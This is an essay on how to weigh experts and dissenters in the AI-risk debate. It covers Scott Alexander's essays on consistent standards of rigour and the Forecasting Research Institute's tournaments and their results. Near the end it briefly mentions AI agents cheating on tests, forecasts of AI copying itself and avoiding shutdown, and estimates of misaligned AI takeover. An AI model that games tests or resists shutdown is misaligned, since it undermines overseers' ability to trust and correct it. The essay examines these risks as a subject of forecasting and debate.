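Nearly every claim, true or false, has some group against it, so the ratio is about 0.88. The same listener's confidence should therefore fall only from 50% to about 47%, a small change that still counts against the dissenter.

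The groups influence one another, but they plainly disagree about AI. If they always agreed, they would amount to a single group and the speaker would have no choice to make.

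## The same tests applied to both sides

Andreessen and Amodei can each call the other the establishment, but both should face the same tests. The table below gives the findings for four groups. The early advocates are Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro in 2008, and the current advocates include Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Amodei. The expert sceptics are LeCun, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor. The self-described dissenters range from investors such as Andreessen and Sacks to scholars such as Gebru and Bender.

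| Test | Early advocates, 2008 | Present advocates | Sceptics with expert standing | Self-described dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Weak for Yudkowsky, better for Omohundro and Bostrom | Strong | Strong | Weak in AI for the investors, stronger for the scholars |
| Argument | Coherent, with gaps | Stronger on what machines could do than on whether they would escape control | Good on limiting AI's power, weaker on whether guardrails would hold | Mostly about motives, with some good technical points |
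| Track record | Poor on dates | Mixed; Hinton and Bengio had expected slower progress | Mixed; Marcus did better than LeCun | Little to score |
| Response to criticism | Good in debate, little peer review | Mixed; some researchers avoid outside review | Good for Narayanan, mixed for LeCun | Poor for Andreessen, mixed for Sacks |
| Interests | Donations from believers | Company shares, salaries and grants | LeCun has a company to promote | Andreessen's firm invests in AI |
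| Independent support | Few separate sources | Broad, but many share donors and friends | Some of Bengio's own colleagues | Investors and scholars who want opposite policies |

Results differ most on the test of standing. In 2008 it counted heavily against the people who worried about AI. Today it doesn't favour either Hinton or LeCun over the other, though both still deserve more weight than Andreessen on how neural networks behave. Anyone who told the public to trust AI researchers in 2009 should have become somewhat more worried when those researchers did. A believer in AI risk who argued in 2009 that credentials prove little can't rest the case on Hinton's prize today.

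How well people responded to criticism did not match their credentials. Yudkowsky answered Hanson at length, although he had no degree. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, spent much of an interview discussing his opponents' state of mind. The test of interests distinguishes the groups least, because every group includes someone who gains from being believed.

The last cell of the table is odd because Andreessen and Gebru want opposite policies, yet both think talk of extinction serves AI companies. Agreement between opponents is better evidence than agreement between allies, but here it is evidence about the companies' motives and has little bearing on whether their machines can be controlled.

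### Other people's cows

Scott Alexander's blog post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) describes how people apply a good standard unfairly. Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who taught that nobody steps into the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that the cow has changed since the rancher bought it, so it is no longer the rancher's cow. But when he deposits his profits, he expects the banker to treat him as the same man next week. His theory of identity might even be correct, but he cheats by applying it only to other people's property.

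Alexander's scientific example is a "Science Czar" who reviews research on the minimum wage. When a study finds that the minimum wage helps the economy, he asks for a stricter statistical threshold, then for a randomised trial, then for assurance that nobody has left unfavourable trials unpublished. Each request is reasonable, but he then declares the debate over when a study of six restaurants in Ohio finds a statistically insignificant trend in the other direction.

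Both sides of the AI debate set tests for their opponents that they don't apply to themselves. Andreessen demanded a testable hypothesis from people who feared AI, but offered no test of his own claim that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. A believer in AI risk makes the same mistake by dismissing a sceptic's low estimate as guesswork and then quoting the median from a survey of AI researchers, who were also guessing. Aaronson noticed that he had asked for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change.

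Alexander's remedy is to look for a control case. Faced with a statistical argument for the truth of the Gospels, he would try it on the Book of Mormon. We can apply a similar substitution check to arguments about dissenters. We write the argument as a general rule without names, find someone on the other side who fits the rule, and see whether the person who made the argument accepts the result. If they don't, they need to point to a relevant difference between the two cases, preferably one they would have accepted before knowing whom it helped.

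Someone who applies different tests to each side is being inconsistent, but their conclusion may still be true. Applying the same tests to both sides proves little, since a person who dismisses everybody does that too.

### Three arguments turned round

An easy objection to Yudkowsky is that he has no degree in the field. Applied generally, the objection means that people without a degree in AI have nothing useful to say about its dangers. That would also rule out Sacks, whose degree is in law, so anyone who quotes Sacks against Yudkowsky doesn't really believe the rule. Each man now has eminent experts for and against him, so it is a weaker defence than it would have been in 2009 to reply that Yudkowsky was contradicting the experts while Sacks has many of them on his side. People who believe in AI risk are inconsistent too if they dismiss Sacks as a mere investor after years of explaining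 that Yudkowsky's schooling didn't matter.

A weaker rule still holds, which is that nobody should take a technical claim on trust from someone without technical training. It applies to both men, but not to arguments readers can check for themselves.

A reader of Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, raised the "they are paid to say it" argument by pretending to be shocked that people with careers in extinction risk rated it higher than other forecasters did, but then admitted to not being quite that cynical. The same argument is a reason to discount the views of LeCun and Andreessen, who both have business interests in AI. If both sides accept the discount, the argument favours either one much less.

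Distinguishing between individuals can still help. Hinton gave up a senior job and Coxon gave up shares, so payment is a poor explanation for what they said when they left. A sceptic who turned down money in order to deny the danger would deserve the same credit.

The objection "his earlier predictions failed" passes this check best, because a fair-minded person can apply it to everyone. Yudkowsky was wrong about nanotechnology and LeCun was wrong about what language models could learn from text, so the objection is unfair only when someone counts one failure and ignores the other.

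The remaining question is whether the failed forecast and the present claim depend on the same reasoning. LeCun's mistake weakens his case that language models can't learn about the physical world, but it hardly affects his proposal for guardrails. Yudkowsky's mistakes count against his near-certainty of doom much more than against the modest claim.

### When unequal treatment is fair

People sometimes have good reasons to be stricter with one side, the simplest being that its claim is bolder. By Bayes' rule, someone who thinks a catastrophe 2% likely needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5 to reach 10%, but about 930 to reach 95%. Confident denial also needs strong evidence, since going from 2% down to one in 100,000 would take evidence favouring safety by about 2,000 to 1. Huang's estimate of 0% should therefore face at least as much suspicion as Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

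Unequal treatment can also be justified when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" begins with a security guard at a shop that almost nobody wants to rob. Every noise he checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is now right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

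Suppose that one noise in 1,000 is a robber, that checking a noise costs $1, and that missing a robber costs $10,000 (these figures are invented). Ignoring 1,000 noises saves $1,000 in checks and loses $10,000 to the robber. In general, checking is worthwhile if:

probability of danger × loss the check would prevent > cost of the check

The guard's one mistake costs ten times as much as all the checks together, so how often he is right doesn't settle the matter. AI risk fell under two of Alexander's examples of rules that are almost always right: "This outsider hasn't disproven the experts" and "This potential threat won't destroy the world."

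Alexander also explains how experts can come to depend on such a rule without anyone noticing. A queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her advisers study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others secretly consult a rock with "The volcano is not erupting" written on it. She punishes the false alarms and promotes the confident advisers, and after 500 years nobody at court studies the lava. The chance of no eruption in those 500 years is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so a court like this would more often than not lose its real experts before the volcano erupted.

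The advisers do further harm by agreeing with one another. A queen who starts out 99.9% sure that the volcano is quiet may become 99.999% sure after hearing them all, although they have given her no new information. Karnofsky and Aaronson made a similar mistake when they treated AI researchers' silence as a considered reply.

Alexander doesn't say how to recognise the rare exceptions, and any crank can claim to be one. His examples support small precautions, such as checking a noise or employing people to study the lava, but evacuating the island whenever the sulphur smells odd would be ruinous. Likewise, the harm a mistake could do is a good reason to fund research on controlling AI even when the danger is fairly improbable, but halting AI development would sacrifice far more and needs a stronger case.

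The remaining reason for unequal treatment is the burden of proof, which usually falls on whoever wants to do something to other people. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt before the state imprisons anyone. An AI company should therefore have to show that a system it may not be able to control is safe enough to release, and a government should have to justify banning all such systems. Neither side can claim that the other always bears the burden.

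The burden of proof matters most when people know little. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might have one too, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Someone who has to prove that a star is likely can rely only on the 1/6, while someone who has to rule one out must account for a chance as high as 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance of this kind, so two people with the same information can reasonably give very different numbers.

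### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether believers and sceptics could persuade each other. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes how 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions, mostly on questions about the near future. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them to teammates and revised them.

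Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the tournament's organisers paid for arguments that persuaded others and for accurate guesses about what other participants would say. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| Median estimate for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
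|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which also reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, since nobody could embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

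Neither group was a fair sample. According to figures that readers quoted beneath the announcement, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, the movement that supplied much of the money for AI safety, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. The way the organisers asked the question may also have affected the answers. In their survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected practised forecasters to be less suggestible, but the organisers hadn't tested this in the tournament.

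Participants from both sides made nearly the same complaint, and both may have been right. McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was worried about AI, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A sceptical participant found that most of the worried participants understood machine learning only superficially.

Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, far above either group's estimate. He wanted moon-landing deniers to defer to experts, and thought it would be hypocritical not to do so himself. But he lowered his estimate only to 20–25%, mainly because McCluskey's account had convinced him that the sceptics' arguments were poor. One of his readers replied that the worriers' arguments looked just as poor to him. Alexander's excuse therefore fails the substitution check, since people on either side can use it to ignore the other.

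### Eight weeks on AI alone

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, in case the tournament had covered too many subjects for anyone to argue properly about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the worried participants, who were all experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, neither group's median shows what experts in general think.

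Over eight weeks the two groups read, held video calls and looked for questions whose answers would soon change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. Some of that movement had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI.

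Believers can't easily blame this on ignorance. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This counts against Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, at least for sceptics as diligent as these.

Such stubbornness is fairly common when researchers who disagree work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed participants in such collaborations about whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

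The two groups had started from different reference classes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

The best question they found that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The break-ins of 2026 are close to the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for, but cheating on a test doesn't show that an agent can keep itself running while people try to stop it.

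Over a longer period they disagreed much less. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years by causing extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Several sceptics also found their own low estimates for this century alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". These sceptics reject the strong claim but would readily accept the modest one.

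### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

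| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results aren't independent, because general progress in language models contributed to all of them. Counting them as a single result, and using each group's average, favours the experts' forecasts by only about 2.5 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give a ratio of about 65 to 1.

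Even a ratio of 65 would apply only to forecasts of AI progress, not to estimates of extinction. Both groups in the follow-up thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards. When the organisers of the original tournament asked superforecasters to suppose that general AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Superforecasters who learn that AI is progressing faster than they expected should therefore worry somewhat more, but faster progress doesn't show that the experts were right about control.

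Across all 38 questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous a participant thought AI was. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. That formula is Alexander's rock, and it did well largely because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, but it would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

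People who want to defer to good forecasters also have to choose which ones. The forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* argued that everyone should revise their views because superforecasters, who predict better than experts, gave a low estimate of existential risk from AI. A reader replied by pointing to Samotsvety, a group with an excellent forecasting record. Its 13 members had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. The two estimates are of different risks, since a takeover need not kill everyone, but that explains only part of such a large gap.

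More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that general AI exists, which the experts thought 9% likely and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the superforecasters will again have been badly wrong about the speed of AI progress, but people could still control the machines.
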